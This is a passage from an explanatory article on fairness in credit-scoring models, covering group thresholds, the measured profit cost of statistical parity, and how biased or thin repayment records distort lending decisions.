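When the models used gender directly, the test detected unfairness. Without gender, most models passed on every fairness measure, but some highly non-linear ones still failed, and training settings strongly affected the result. Fixing a single variable could be enough for a model to pass while preserving its overall predictive performance, and this gave a better trade-off between fairness and performance than methods that retrain the model.

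A lender can pass such a test without achieving parity. If it approves 75% of men and 65% of women, the difference is statistically significant under the usual test with 200 applicants of each sex but not with 100. A small lender could therefore pass with a gap that would make a large one fail, and a repair that makes a gap statistically insignificant may leave much of it in place.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, change the model to equalise the effort that rejected applicants need to win approval, rather than approval rates. They define effort as the smallest weighted change in things like income or debt that would get an applicant approved. If one rejected applicant needs $200 more income and a similar one needs $400, the second needs more effort, even if their groups have the same approval rate.

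On mortgage data, rejected women needed more effort than rejected men to qualify for a loan, even when models met standard fairness criteria. Fang and colleagues added a penalty for this difference during training. When they treated each financial characteristic as independent, the penalty cut the effort gap by more than 50% with modest changes in predictions. When they allowed one change to affect others, as when higher income lowers a debt ratio, it cut the gap by more than 90%, but predictions worsened more and expected losses rose. Risk-adjusted returns fell in both versions but stayed positive.

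An average over rejected applicants can mislead. Suppose three rejected women need $100, $100 and $700 more income for approval, an average of $300. If the lender relaxes its rule by $100 for women, it approves two of them and the third now needs $600. All three are better off, yet the average for rejected women has doubled.

### Gains that fail on new applicants

Anyone who already knows the outcomes can write a rule that looks better than the lender's model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, give the absurd example of a rule that approves past applicants only if they are known to have repaid, and approves everyone who has applied since the model went into use. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in approval rates on the new, but it is worthless as a lending rule. A very flexible model can do something similar, less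 obviously, by memorising its training data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by how well it can reasonably be expected to perform in future, which favours simple models over complicated ones when there is no fresh data to test them on.

They also tried a simple search on two datasets, one used to predict high incomes from US census data and one on German credit. They trained 10,000 slightly different versions of each model, drew 100 at random, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people and tested it on another. On the census data, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average of the 100. Performance also improved for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but fell for logistic regression. On the German data, which are much smaller and had little gap to begin with, no reduction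 was statistically significant.

The search also often missed the best model. On the census data, the model with the smallest gap in the first test also had the smallest gap in the second test 30% to 73% of the time, compared with less than 2% on the German data. Even a conscientious lender will therefore reject some models that later prove to have smaller gaps, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that.

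*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a formal test of whether an alternative exists, allowing for the limits of finite data. The alternative must be no less accurate for either group than the existing model.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the model with the smallest gap is also computationally hard, but they show that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close. The difficulty of finding the best model does not excuse a lender that needs only a worthwhile improvement.

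### What no search removes

Laufer and colleagues prove how good a model must be before equal approval rates necessarily cost something. They measure utility as t − λ × f, where t and f are again the approval rates among repayers and defaulters, and λ is the weight on approving defaulters. A rule with equal approval rates and at least the same utility exists if and only if the lender's utility is no higher than

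1 − min(n_A / n_repay, λ × n_B / n_default) × (b_A − b_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n_repay and n_default are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and group A has the higher base rate. In the five-band example λ is 0.95, so the limit is 1 − 0.619 × 0.088, or about 0.946. This corresponds to a profit of 1,528, whereas the unconstrained lender earns only 600.

The rules the theorem counts include some that nobody could write without knowing in advance who will repay, so it does not show that the lender could have parity without losing profit. Laufer and colleagues say that a reasonable model may not be able to match those rules. With only the five bands to go on, the most the lender can earn under parity is still 530. The theorem shows that arithmetic alone does not make a large gap unavoidable, but it does not tell a lender how to find a better model.

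Better information reduces the conflict. The table shows how much the lender in the five-band example would earn, and how much parity would cost it, at three levels of knowledge.

| What the lender knows | Gap in approval rates | Maximum profit | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's base rate only | 100 points | 260 | 180 (69%) |
| The five bands | 30 points | 600 | 70 (12%) |
| Exactly who will repay | 8.8 points | 1,616 | 88 (5%) |

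The cost of parity falls at each step as a share of profit, but its absolute amount rises at the last step because the lender now gives up a certain gain with every repayer it turns away.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* found the same pattern when it compared applicants from low- and moderate-income areas with everyone else. Like the five-band example, it assumes that four repaid loans make up for one default. It set separate thresholds for the two groups to bring approval rates among repayers closer together. On its own, this reduced profit and increased defaults in the lower-income areas. Combining a more advanced model with any of the paper's fairness goals raised both fairness and profit, and left applicants from other areas no worse off. The better model reduced the drawbacks of the fairness goal but did not eliminate them.

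More accurate models can also widen the gap between groups. In the earlier example, the mixed group's approval rate fell once the lender could tell its safer half from its riskier half. Hurlin and colleagues cite a 2022 study of US mortgages by Fuster and others, in which machine learning widened the interest-rate gap separating Black and Hispanic borrowers from White and Asian borrowers.

No model can remove the last 8.8 points, which are the difference in base rates. To close that part of the gap, a lender would have to change its terms so that more people in group B could repay, or accept the cost of parity.

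## Enforcing parity after the model is optimised, and what it costs

A lender whose best model approves one group more often than another can equalise approval rates without retraining it. In this approach, called post-processing, the lender keeps the model's scores and changes the decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) point out in *Fairness in Credit Scoring* that this is practical because it requires access only to the scores, while replacing a scorecard may require a regulator's approval.

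### Setting the thresholds

The lender starts with applicants whose scores and groups it knows but whose records it did not use to train the model. It then takes six steps.

1. Estimate repayment probabilities. The lender fits a curve that turns scores into probabilities, separately for each group, and checks that about 80% of the people with an estimate of 0.8 did repay, and so on for other estimates.
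2. Rank each group's applicants by probability and work out the profit from approving the top 1%, the top 2% and so on up to everyone. This gives each group a curve of profit against approval rate.
3. Add the curves and choose the approval rate with the highest total.
4. Set each group's threshold at the probability of the last person who gets a loan at that rate.
5. If several people share that probability and there are loans for only some of them, hold a lottery.
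6. Apply the thresholds to new applicants and see whether the approval rates and the profit come out as expected.

In the five-band example with groups of equal size, steps 2 and 3 produce these figures.

| Common approval rate | Profit from group A | Profit from group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 25% | 200 | 155 | 355 |
| 45% | 315 | 195 | 510 |
| 55% | 365 | 165 | 530 |
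| 70% | 395 | 120 | 515 |
| 75% | 405 | 70 | 475 |
| 100% | 260 | −180 | 80 |

The total peaks at 55% but changes little on either side. At 70% the lender earns only 15 units less and makes 300 more loans, half of them in each group. Group A then gets 50 fewer loans than it would from the unconstrained lender, instead of 200 fewer. A lender that chooses the peak may therefore level down a good deal for a very small gain.

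Step 1 is the least secure because the lender has repayment records only for people it has lent to. Parity lowers group B's threshold from 0.80 to 0.74, and the lender has few or no records for borrowers in that range. If the new borrowers' true chance of repaying were 0.68, each of the 100 new loans would lose 0.6 units instead of 0.3, and parity would cost 100 units instead of 70.

To equalise approval rates, the lender needs only a ranking of the applicants within each group, and it can check the result on everyone who applies, including the people it refuses. It needs repayment data only to choose a profitable rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a method by Feldman and others that converts each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group and then applies one cut-off. Approving everyone above the 45th percentile, for example, gives each group an approval rate of 55%.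 They add that this is the most profitable way to equalise rates only if the lender converts the repayment probabilities themselves. Converting income, debts and other inputs to percentiles before scoring is generally less profitable.

The lottery in step 5 is unnecessary without parity. As Zeng and colleagues note, an unconstrained lender can treat people exactly at the break-even point however it likes, because it expects neither profit nor loss on them. Under parity the number of loans is fixed, so in the example each of the 250 people in group B's 0.74 band gets a 40% chance of a loan. A finer score would split the band, so fewer people would face the lottery.

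Step 6 may need more data than a small lender has. Suppose the true approval rate is 55% in both groups. With 1,000 new applicants in each, the measured rates will differ by up to about 4 points by chance in 95% of samples. With 10,000 in each, the figure is about 1.4 points. The mix of applicants also changes over time, so the lender has to repeat the exercise.

Hardt and colleagues point out that whoever sets the thresholds needs only summary statistics about scores, groups and repayment. A lender could therefore set them without exposing anyone's application.

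### Why retraining may gain nothing

A lender does no better by building parity into the model from the start than by enforcing it afterwards if its score is already as accurate as the data allow and it can use each applicant's group when it decides.

Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing can match the expected profit of any lending rule that satisfies parity, however the lender trained it. For each new applicant, the lender picks at random another person from the same group with the same estimated chance of repaying, and gives the applicant the decision that the rule would give that person. Each group's approval rate stays the same. So does the expected profit, because people in the same group with the same estimate are equally likely to repay. This procedure counts as post-processing because it uses only the estimate and the group. The argument works for any criterion that depends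 only on group, decision and repayment, including equal opportunity and equalized odds.

Real scores fall short of the ideal, but for equal opportunity and equalized odds the same paper gives a limit on the resulting loss. Let d be the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of a group's repayers or defaulters who pass using the lender's score and the share who would pass using the ideal one. Post-processing the lender's score then loses at most 2√2 × d more per applicant than the best fair rule, on a scale where the worst mistake loses 1. If d is 0.02, the limit is about 0.057. The unconstrained lender in the five-band example earns only 0.075 per applicant on the same scale, so the limit would still allow a loss equal to about three quarters of its profit. Hardt and colleagues advise lenders to invest in better data first and to post-process only when they can no longer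 do so.

The two approaches can also lead to the same rule. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers cases where several characteristics, such as race and sex, matter at once. A lender can shift each applicant's threshold after training, or it can weight mistakes about each applicant during training so that the finished model already applies those shifted thresholds.

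Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, give a formula for what the lender gives up by either route. In the notation used for loans, it is

cost = (g + l) × the sum of |p − c| over everyone whose decision changes

In the five-band example, enforcing parity denies loans to 200 people who are 0.04 above the break-even point and grants loans to 100 people who are 0.06 below it. Since 200 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.06 = 14, multiplying by 5 gives 70, the cost found earlier. The cost of parity therefore depends on how many decisions change and how far those applicants are from the break-even point, so changing a decision close to that point costs almost nothing.

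Wilms and Heitz turn the idea into a benchmark for any lending system. They try every pair of group thresholds on a fine grid and discard each pair that another beats on both profit and fairness. With 1,000 possible thresholds per group, and rules that can approve people either above or below a threshold, there are four million combinations. The remaining pairs form a frontier that no rule using the same data can cross. An auditor can draw this frontier using only the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group and the lender's gains and losses, and then measure how far the lender's system falls short of it.

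The auditor still has to estimate the distributions accurately. A crude model's estimates bunch around the average, which produces a different frontier from the one a better-informed lender would face. The method also handles only one fairness score at a time, so it cannot be used for equalized odds, which sets two conditions.

### When the finished model keeps too little information

Post-processing works badly on a model that has discarded information the lender would need for the correction. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) shows that correcting even the best unconstrained model can give much worse results than training a fair one, if the unconstrained model was trained only to get yes-or-no answers right.

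An invented example shows the problem. Half of all applicants would repay. Group A contains 90% of the repayers, and group B contains 90% of the defaulters. The lender also knows who has kept up with their rent. In each group, 85% of repayers and 15% of defaulters have done so. The most accurate yes-or-no rule ignores rent, approves all of group A and refuses all of group B, which is the right decision for 90% of applicants.

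A lender that keeps only those answers cannot tell two members of the same group apart. To satisfy either equalized odds or parity, it has to give everybody the same chance of a loan, and it is then right half the time. A rule that approved everyone who had paid their rent would also satisfy equalized odds, but it would be right 85% of the time.

If the lender had kept probabilities, it would have lost nothing. In group A, people who paid their rent have a 98% chance of repaying, and the others have a 61% chance. In group B, the chances are 39% and 2%. With thresholds of 80% for group A and 20% for group B, the lender would approve exactly those who paid their rent.

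The same paper finds that if the lender limits itself to one family of models, a loss can remain even with training methods suited to estimating probabilities. The best simple formula without a fairness requirement may weigh income and debts differently from the best one with it, and new thresholds cannot change the weights.

The largest test suggests that this rarely matters in practice. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared more than 11,000 trained models on 11 prediction tasks from six datasets. In every case, post-processing the most accurate model could reach any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. The comparison covered only accuracy and error rates, so it is only indirect evidence that the same holds for approval rates and profit.

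### When the lender cannot use the group

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. US lenders' models leave out race and sex, and whether the law would allow such thresholds is a question of its own. Menon and Williamson worked out the best rule for a decision-maker in this position. The lender needs two models, one for the chance of repayment, p, and one for the chance that the applicant belongs to group A, q. When it measures unfairness as the difference in approval rates, it approves the applicant if

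p > c + λ × (q − s)

where s is group A's share of applicants and λ sets how strongly the lender corrects the gap. If the lender knows the group, q is either 1 or 0 and there are just two thresholds. With s at 0.5 and λ at 0.12, they are 0.86 and 0.74, as in the five-band example. If it has to guess, the threshold varies from person to person. In either case it can change λ without retraining a model.

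Menon and Williamson tested this on German credit records, with applicants grouped by whether they were over 25. They combined two ordinary logistic regressions and compared the result with a method that builds the fairness requirement into training. Their simpler approach was generally competitive and made fewer errors at the strictest levels of fairness.

The best rule that ignores group membership can still cost far more than the best rule that uses it. Suppose the lender in the five-band example cannot see an applicant's group but knows which of two occupations the applicant has. In every band, 80% of group A and 20% of group B work in the first occupation, and occupation adds nothing to the repayment estimate. The table compares the cheapest way to reach parity when the lender can use group membership, only occupation, or neither.

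| What the lender can use besides the estimate | Common approval rate | Profit | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 55% | 530 | 70 (12%) |
| Occupation | 60.8% | 484 | 116 (19%) |
| Nothing | 60% | 160 | 440 (73%) |

When the lender uses occupation as well as the estimate, it refuses people at 0.84 in the first occupation and accepts people at 0.74 in the second. It closes the last point of the gap by refusing a few people at 0.90 in the first occupation. When it uses the estimate alone, its cheapest option is to refuse the safest band, because three quarters of the people in it belong to group A, and lend to the next three bands, though no lender would do this deliberately.

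The occupation rule also harms some of the people parity is meant to help. It takes loans away from 40 members of group B who work in the first occupation and have an 84% chance of repaying, and gives loans to 200 members who work in the second and have a 74% chance.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies systems of this type, in which the developer uses group membership in training but not as an input to the finished model. The paper shows that when other features are correlated with group membership, such a system indirectly treats the groups differently. When those features reveal membership only partly, the system discriminates among members of the same group. In general, it also gives a worse trade-off between accuracy and equal rates than openly using group membership would.

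*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) repeats an example from computer science. A rule that does not use sex as an input equalises selection rates for men and women by favouring people in sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in machine learning. This leaves women in machine learning worse off. The paper adds that once people respond to the incentives, such a rule may worsen the injustice it was meant to correct.

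A developer may also end up with group thresholds without intending to. Wilms and Heitz examined a published training method that balances accuracy against the gap in approval rates and does not give the model the protected characteristic. They used census data on who earns more than $50,000. Once the method had narrowed the gap to 5 points, they compared decisions with people's estimated probabilities and found that the model had in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other. These thresholds were blurred, and the model was less accurate than an ordinary logistic regression with group thresholds. It was also less accurate when neither method corrected for fairness, so the lack of the protected characteristic does not explain the whole difference.

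### Meeting several criteria at once

A lender might have to meet more than one fairness criterion. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) post-process a finished model to meet several at once, within a set tolerance. They use the ROC curves described earlier. Given the base rates, statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity can all be calculated from the shares of repayers and defaulters approved in each group. A program searches for one achievable point per group that keeps every gap within the tolerance at the smallest loss of accuracy. It then reproduces those points by setting group thresholds and randomly reversing a small number of decisions.

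The experiment used 30% of the data for training, another 35% for setting the thresholds and the rest for testing, and was repeated 50 times. The table shows the results for US income records with five groups. The four criteria are parity, equal approval among people with high incomes, equal approval among people without high incomes, and predictive parity, each with a tolerance of 5 points.

| Rule | Accuracy | Largest gap in approval rates | Largest gap in predictive parity |
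|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 79% | 25 points | 23 points |
| Parity only, by another recent method | 78% | 6 points | 35 points |
| All four criteria | 69% | 5 points | 7 points |

Enforcing parity alone lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and enforcing all four criteria lowered it by ten. Parity also widened the gap in predictive parity, because equalising the approval rates brought in people from some groups who were less likely to have a high income. The pattern was the same on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, where accuracy fell from 68% to 67% with parity and to 61% with all four criteria.

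Better estimation would not have recovered the loss. Even thresholds chosen using the test data, which no real decision-maker would have, reached only 69% and 62%. A different set of criteria can be worse. Jiang and Dobriban required equal opportunity, predictive parity and an equal share of mistakes among the people turned down. Even with a looser tolerance of 10 points, accuracy on the income data fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in approval rates widened to 48 points.

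### Measured costs on credit data

The best-known estimate of what parity costs a lender comes from Hardt and colleagues, who used the 2003 credit scores described earlier. The Federal Reserve had used the same scores in a report to Congress. Hardt and colleagues divided people into Asian, Black, Hispanic and white groups and set the break-even point at 82%. The data contained only scores, race and defaults, so they could change only the thresholds.

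| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Parity cost 30.2% of the profit, more than four times as much as equal opportunity. Under parity, Black people who would not default could get a loan more easily than others, whereas a single threshold had made it harder for them.

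These percentages describe a hypothetical lender, because the study counted defaults on any account, which are far more common than defaults on a single new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the inflated rate to show the differences between the criteria more clearly. A lender with real default rates would also have a different ratio of losses to gains, so its cost of parity could be higher or lower than 30%.

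Kozodoi and colleagues used seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants each. They compared people under 25, who made up 2% to 20% of applicants, with everyone else. They tested eight methods that alter the training data, the training itself or the finished model's output, and measured the profit per euro lent. The table shows the average change from an unconstrained model.

| Method | What it alters | Gap in approval rates | Profit |
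|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Training data | 66% smaller | −23% |
| Disparate impact remover | Training data | 5% smaller | −11% |
| Prejudice remover | Training | 12% smaller | −4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | 9% smaller | −14% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Training | 7% larger | −7% |
| Reject option classification | Finished model's output | 75% smaller | −31% |
| Equalized odds processor | Finished model's output | 26% smaller | −60% |
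| Platt scaling | Finished model's output | 85% larger | −27% |

The prejudice remover adds a penalty during training when the model's predictions depend on the protected characteristic. It reduced profit the least but left most of the gap in place. Reject option classification closed the largest share of the gap and reduced profit by nearly a third. Platt scaling fits scores to repayment separately in each group, as in step 1 of the procedure above. On its own it widened the gap, as expected, because accurate estimates for each group produce the unequal rates.

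Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that post-processing is easy to introduce but expensive, and that changing the training gives a better balance. This need not contradict the proof that retraining gains nothing, because none of the three post-processing methods they tested is the most profitable way to reach parity. Reject option classification, for example, approves applicants from the disadvantaged group whose scores are within some distance of 0.5 and refuses everyone else in that range. This moves both groups' thresholds by the same amount. When one group is much smaller, the most profitable rule that reaches parity moves the small group's threshold a long way and the large group's hardly at all. The groups in these datasets were defined by age, and at least four applicants in five were 25 or over, so moving the thresholds equally probably cost far more than necessary.

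They also measured how much profit a lender loses as the fairness limit tightens, using the average gap in error rates between the groups instead of the gap in approval rates. The two measures ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95. Bringing the error gap below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9% of profit, and removing it completely cost more than 35%. They take this as evidence that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at fairly low cost. But 0.2 is a loose standard, since the unconstrained lender in the five-band example, which approves 75% of one group and 45% of the other, has an error gap of only 0.26.

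The bail study measures the effect of parity as an increase in crime instead of a financial loss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained their own risk model without race. They chose thresholds that would detain 30% of defendants, set them on 70% of the records, tested them on the rest and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Under parity, 17% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the safest rule would have released, and an equal number of higher-risk defendants went free. This produced the 9% increase in violent crime mentioned earlier. Requiring equal detention rates only among people who would not reoffend violently raised violent crime by 7%, and requiring them among people with similar numbers of past convictions raised it by 4%.

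### Why the estimates differ so much

The cost of enforcing parity depends heavily on the lender's break-even point. The table repeats the five-band example with the gain on a repaid loan fixed at 1 and the loss on a default varied.

| Loss on default | Break-even point | Approved without parity, A and B | Common rate under parity | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100%, 100% | 100% | none |
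| 2 | 0.67 | 90%, 70% | 90% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 75%, 45% | 55% | 11.7% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 55%, 25% | 30% | 15.9% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 30%, 10% | 10% | 50% |

The applicants are the same in every row, but the cost of parity ranges from zero to half the profit. A lender with a low break-even point reaches parity by raising group B's approval rate to group A's, while one with a very high break-even point lowers group A's rate to group B's. Parity therefore costs least, and is least likely to lower group A's approval rate, when a lender loses little on a default compared with what it earns on a repaid loan.

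Kozodoi and colleagues assume that a default costs the lender 27.5% of the loan on average and that a repaid loan earns 26.6%, so the lender breaks even when the probability of repayment is about 0.51. Their profit formula also charges the lender for refusing someone who would have repaid, which lowers the break-even probability to about 0.34. Default rates in the seven datasets were between 4% and 33%, so a good model would approve most applicants of any age, and parity should cost little. The losses of 31% and 60% reported above therefore seem to come from faults in the methods.

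Parity seems to sacrifice little in studies that measure accuracy because accuracy counts every mistake equally, which puts the break-even point at 0.5. Jiang and Dobriban's one-point loss of accuracy is therefore a poor guide for a lender who loses the gain on four good loans with each default. Their study and that of Wilms and Heitz are recent, but their tests on real data measure accuracy on income and criminal records, so they cannot replace the older estimates of lending profit.

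A wider gap between groups costs more to close because the lender must change more decisions, including some further from the break-even point. For the same reason, the last part of a gap costs more to close than the first, so estimates that allow a gap of 5 or 20 points are not comparable with estimates for exact parity. In the five-band example, a lender that leaves a 10-point gap gives up 40 units, compared with 70 for exact parity.

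Better scores usually reduce the cost of parity as a share of profit, as they did in the five-band example. Hardt and colleagues used one general-purpose score from 2003, while a lender today may have thousands of variables, so their 30% figure could well be too high for a modern lender with a similar break-even point and gap between groups.

All of these percentages are based on profit before running costs. The lender in the five-band example earns 600 without parity and 530 with it. If staff, software and marketing cost 400, the remaining profit falls from 200 to 130, a loss of 35%. A lender with thin margins may therefore lose a much larger share of its profit to parity than the published percentages, which will be about right for a lender with low running costs.

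## Whether repayment records are a fair yardstick

US lenders refuse Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants more often than White and Asian ones. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues point out in a 2025 working paper that the Black and Hispanic borrowers whom lenders accept also default more often. A defender of a single threshold would see the defaults as the reason for the refusals, but this explanation works only if recorded defaults are a good measure of how likely people are to repay. Estimates of how much utility lenders lose under statistical parity depend on the same assumption.

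Repayment records can be misleading. They contain nothing about people who never got a loan, and they predict poorly for people with short credit histories. They also do not show whether a default came from the borrower's circumstances or from the terms of the loan.

### People the lender refused

Suppose 85% of seasonal workers would repay a loan, and a lender needs a repayment rate of 80% to break even. It makes 20 early loans to seasonal workers, and five of them default. The lender puts their chance of repaying at 75% and stops lending to them. Five or more defaults in 20 loans would happen about 17% of the time, and the lender never discovers its mistake because it makes no more loans to them. If it had overestimated their chance of repaying, it would have kept lending, and later defaults would have corrected the estimate.

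With 200 early loans, the chance of such a mistake falls to about 2%, so the groups most at risk are those the lender has rarely lent to. The mistake also makes the lender misjudge the cost of parity. If parity made the lender approve seasonal workers, it would expect to lose 0.25 units on each loan but would actually gain 0.25.

Past refusals can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose 100 applicants in each of two groups have identical files. Half of each group have a steady job, which the file omits but a loan officer learns about at interview. Of those with steady jobs, 90% would repay, as would 70% of the rest. The officer lends to everyone in group A, but in group B only to people with steady jobs. The records then show repayment rates of 80% in group A and 90% in group B, although the true rate is 80% in both. A lender that relies on these records will earn less from group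 B than it expects.

Lenders sometimes treat matching applicants differently. *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit* (Kabir and Ruan, 2023) studied an experiment that removed names from online loan applications. When lenders could see names, ethnic minority applicants were 10.6% less likely to receive an offer than otherwise identical majority applicants. The difference disappeared when names were removed. Kabir and Ruan found no significant racial gap in loan performance. Repayment records don't show whether applicants denied an offer because of their names would have repaid.

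Researchers can fill part of that gap by looking at refused applicants' other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) does this with credit reports on 50 million US consumers. It counts refused mortgage applicants as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan. Among people who did get a mortgage, this measure closely tracked mortgage default. It is still a substitute, since someone short of money may skip a card payment to keep up with the mortgage.

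### Thin credit files

A credit file is thin if it covers few accounts or few years. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants have the same risks. In each, 50 people have a 95% chance of repaying and 50 have a 55% chance. A score labels each person a good or bad risk. It is right for 90% of group A, who have long files, but for only 60% of group B, whose files are thin. Among people with a good score, the average chance of repaying is 91% in group A and 79% in group B, so a lender that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

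This lender earns 27.5 units. It could equalise approval rates by approving the 50 people in group B with good scores, which would cost 2.5 units, or 9% of its profit. If group B's files were as informative as group A's, the rates would be equal anyway and the profit would double.

Blattner and Nelson found such a difference in VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score. They used the same test as the personal-loan audit, which measures how often a score ranks a non-defaulter above a defaulter. On this test, the score was 7% less accurate for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

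Differences in people's credit files accounted for about half of the accuracy gap. The score ranked such pairs correctly 72% of the time for people with one or two accounts and 85% of the time for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. The score was also less accurate for people with a serious past default than for people with clean files (72% against 82%), and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have such a default.

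The rest came mainly from people with clean credit files, whose first default is hard to predict. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults less predictable. They also tested whether some borrowers' defaults were missing because payday lenders do not report them to the main credit bureaus. Adding payday-loan records did not narrow the gap.

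They then estimated how mortgage lenders would decide if scores were equally precise for everyone. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and just over half of the others. Equal precision would raise the minority rate by 8 points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from lenders approving creditworthy applicants they now refuse. The approval rate for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also identify bad risks they now accept.

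These figures come from a model that assumes bell-shaped distributions of risk and noise, and lenders that compete until they make no profit. If the figures are roughly right, lenders could use better information to close much of the racial gap in mortgage approvals without making loans they expect to lose money on. Automated lending could also widen disparities if it relies on too little information. When Blattner and Nelson limited the lender's information in the model to the credit score, the gap in mistaken refusals widened.

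### Whether a more flexible model helps

Blattner and Nelson also trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 items from their credit reports. They tried training a separate model for each group and giving the smaller group as much weight as the larger one. Neither change meaningfully narrowed the accuracy gap. They conclude that the problem is in the credit reports and that better prediction methods cannot fix it.

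Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used a panel of one million American households from 2004 to 2015 to compare a common credit score with a machine-learning model based on the same kind of information. The score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that did not match their actual chance of default. The model ranked people more accurately (91% against 85%), and the gains were largest for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled thin credit files and past defaults better.

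One reason for this improvement is that the commercial score gives more weight than the model does to factors that predict default poorly. The length of a person's credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in the score but 8% of the variation in the model's rankings. Recent applications for credit account for 10% in the score and 5% in the model's rankings. People who are new to borrowing therefore rank higher under the model.

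The studies differ in ways that may explain part of the disagreement. Albanesi and Vamossy covered everyone with a credit record, while Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants. Albanesi and Vamossy could infer race only from ZIP codes, while Blattner and Nelson used names and addresses. For both reasons, Blattner and Nelson's study is better evidence on racial gaps in mortgage approvals. Both studies found that existing scores serve minority borrowers worse.

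A more accurate model need not help everyone equally. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared machine learning with logistic regression for predicting mortgage default, using 9.4 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. According to their own summary of the research, about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers would gain from machine learning by getting a lower risk estimate, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

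The difference could have two causes. A flexible model can find relationships that a simple formula misses, such as risk that rises steeply below a certain income. It can also combine permitted variables in ways that reveal a borrower's race. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the difference to flexibility. Everyone in their data had received a mortgage, so the results do not show how refused applicants would fare.

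### When the loan causes the default

Suppose two groups of 100 borrowers have the same incomes and bills, and each person borrows $10,000 for three years. Group A pays 12% interest, or $332 a month, and group B pays 24%, or $392. In each group, ten people can spare less than $332 a month and eight can spare between $332 and $392. So ten people default in group A and 18 in group B.

A model trained on these records will correctly predict more defaults in group B, but the prediction holds only for loans at 24%. At 12% the two groups would default at the same rate. If lenders use the prediction to justify charging group B 24%, they cause the extra defaults that seem to prove them right. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this, because its predictions come true.

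Loan terms can favour a disadvantaged group. In the personal-loan audit, the platform charged Black borrowers too little for their risk. Errors in the records can also favour such a group. Blattner and Nelson cite evidence that lenders let borrowers postpone payments more often in areas with more minority residents. If so, the records may understate defaults there.

### How a fairness constraint can raise accuracy

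If repayment records are biased against a group, a rule that looks less accurate when judged against them may actually be more accurate. Suppose a lender has 3,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of each group look good on file, and 80% of those would repay, compared with 20% of the others. The most accurate rule approves the half of each group that looks good on file and is right for 80% of applicants.

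Suppose the records wrongly list half of group B's repayers as defaulters. Of the 500 people in group B who look good, 400 would repay, but the records list only 200 as repayers. A model trained to make the fewest mistakes on these records will refuse everyone in group B.

Equal opportunity prevents this. Among people recorded as repayers, 80% in each group look good (1,200 of 1,500 in group A and 200 of 250 in group B), so approving the half of each group that looks good satisfies the constraint. Refusing everyone in group B would satisfy it only if the lender also refused everyone in group A, which would add far too many mistakes.

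| Rule | Accuracy measured on the records | True accuracy if half of B's repayers have the wrong label | True accuracy if the records are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest recorded mistakes (refuse all of group B) | 78.75% | 72.5% | 78.75% |
| Equal opportunity (approve the good-looking half of each group) | 76.25% | 80% | 76.25% |

The constraint seems to cost 2.5 points of accuracy, but with the biased labels it really adds 7.5. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that equal opportunity recovers the most accurate rule in this way for a whole family of biases, including records that are missing as well as records that are wrong. The proof needs these assumptions:

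- The two groups would repay equally often, and the best rule approves the same share of each.
- The best rule makes mistakes equally often in both groups, and at random.
- The bias affects only group B, and it strikes repayers there regardless of their other characteristics.
- Group B is not too large, and repayment is not too hard to predict. If group B supplies a quarter of the applicants or fewer, it is enough that the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time.
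- The lender has unlimited data and can see or infer each applicant's group.

The theorem also counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it does not directly concern profit.

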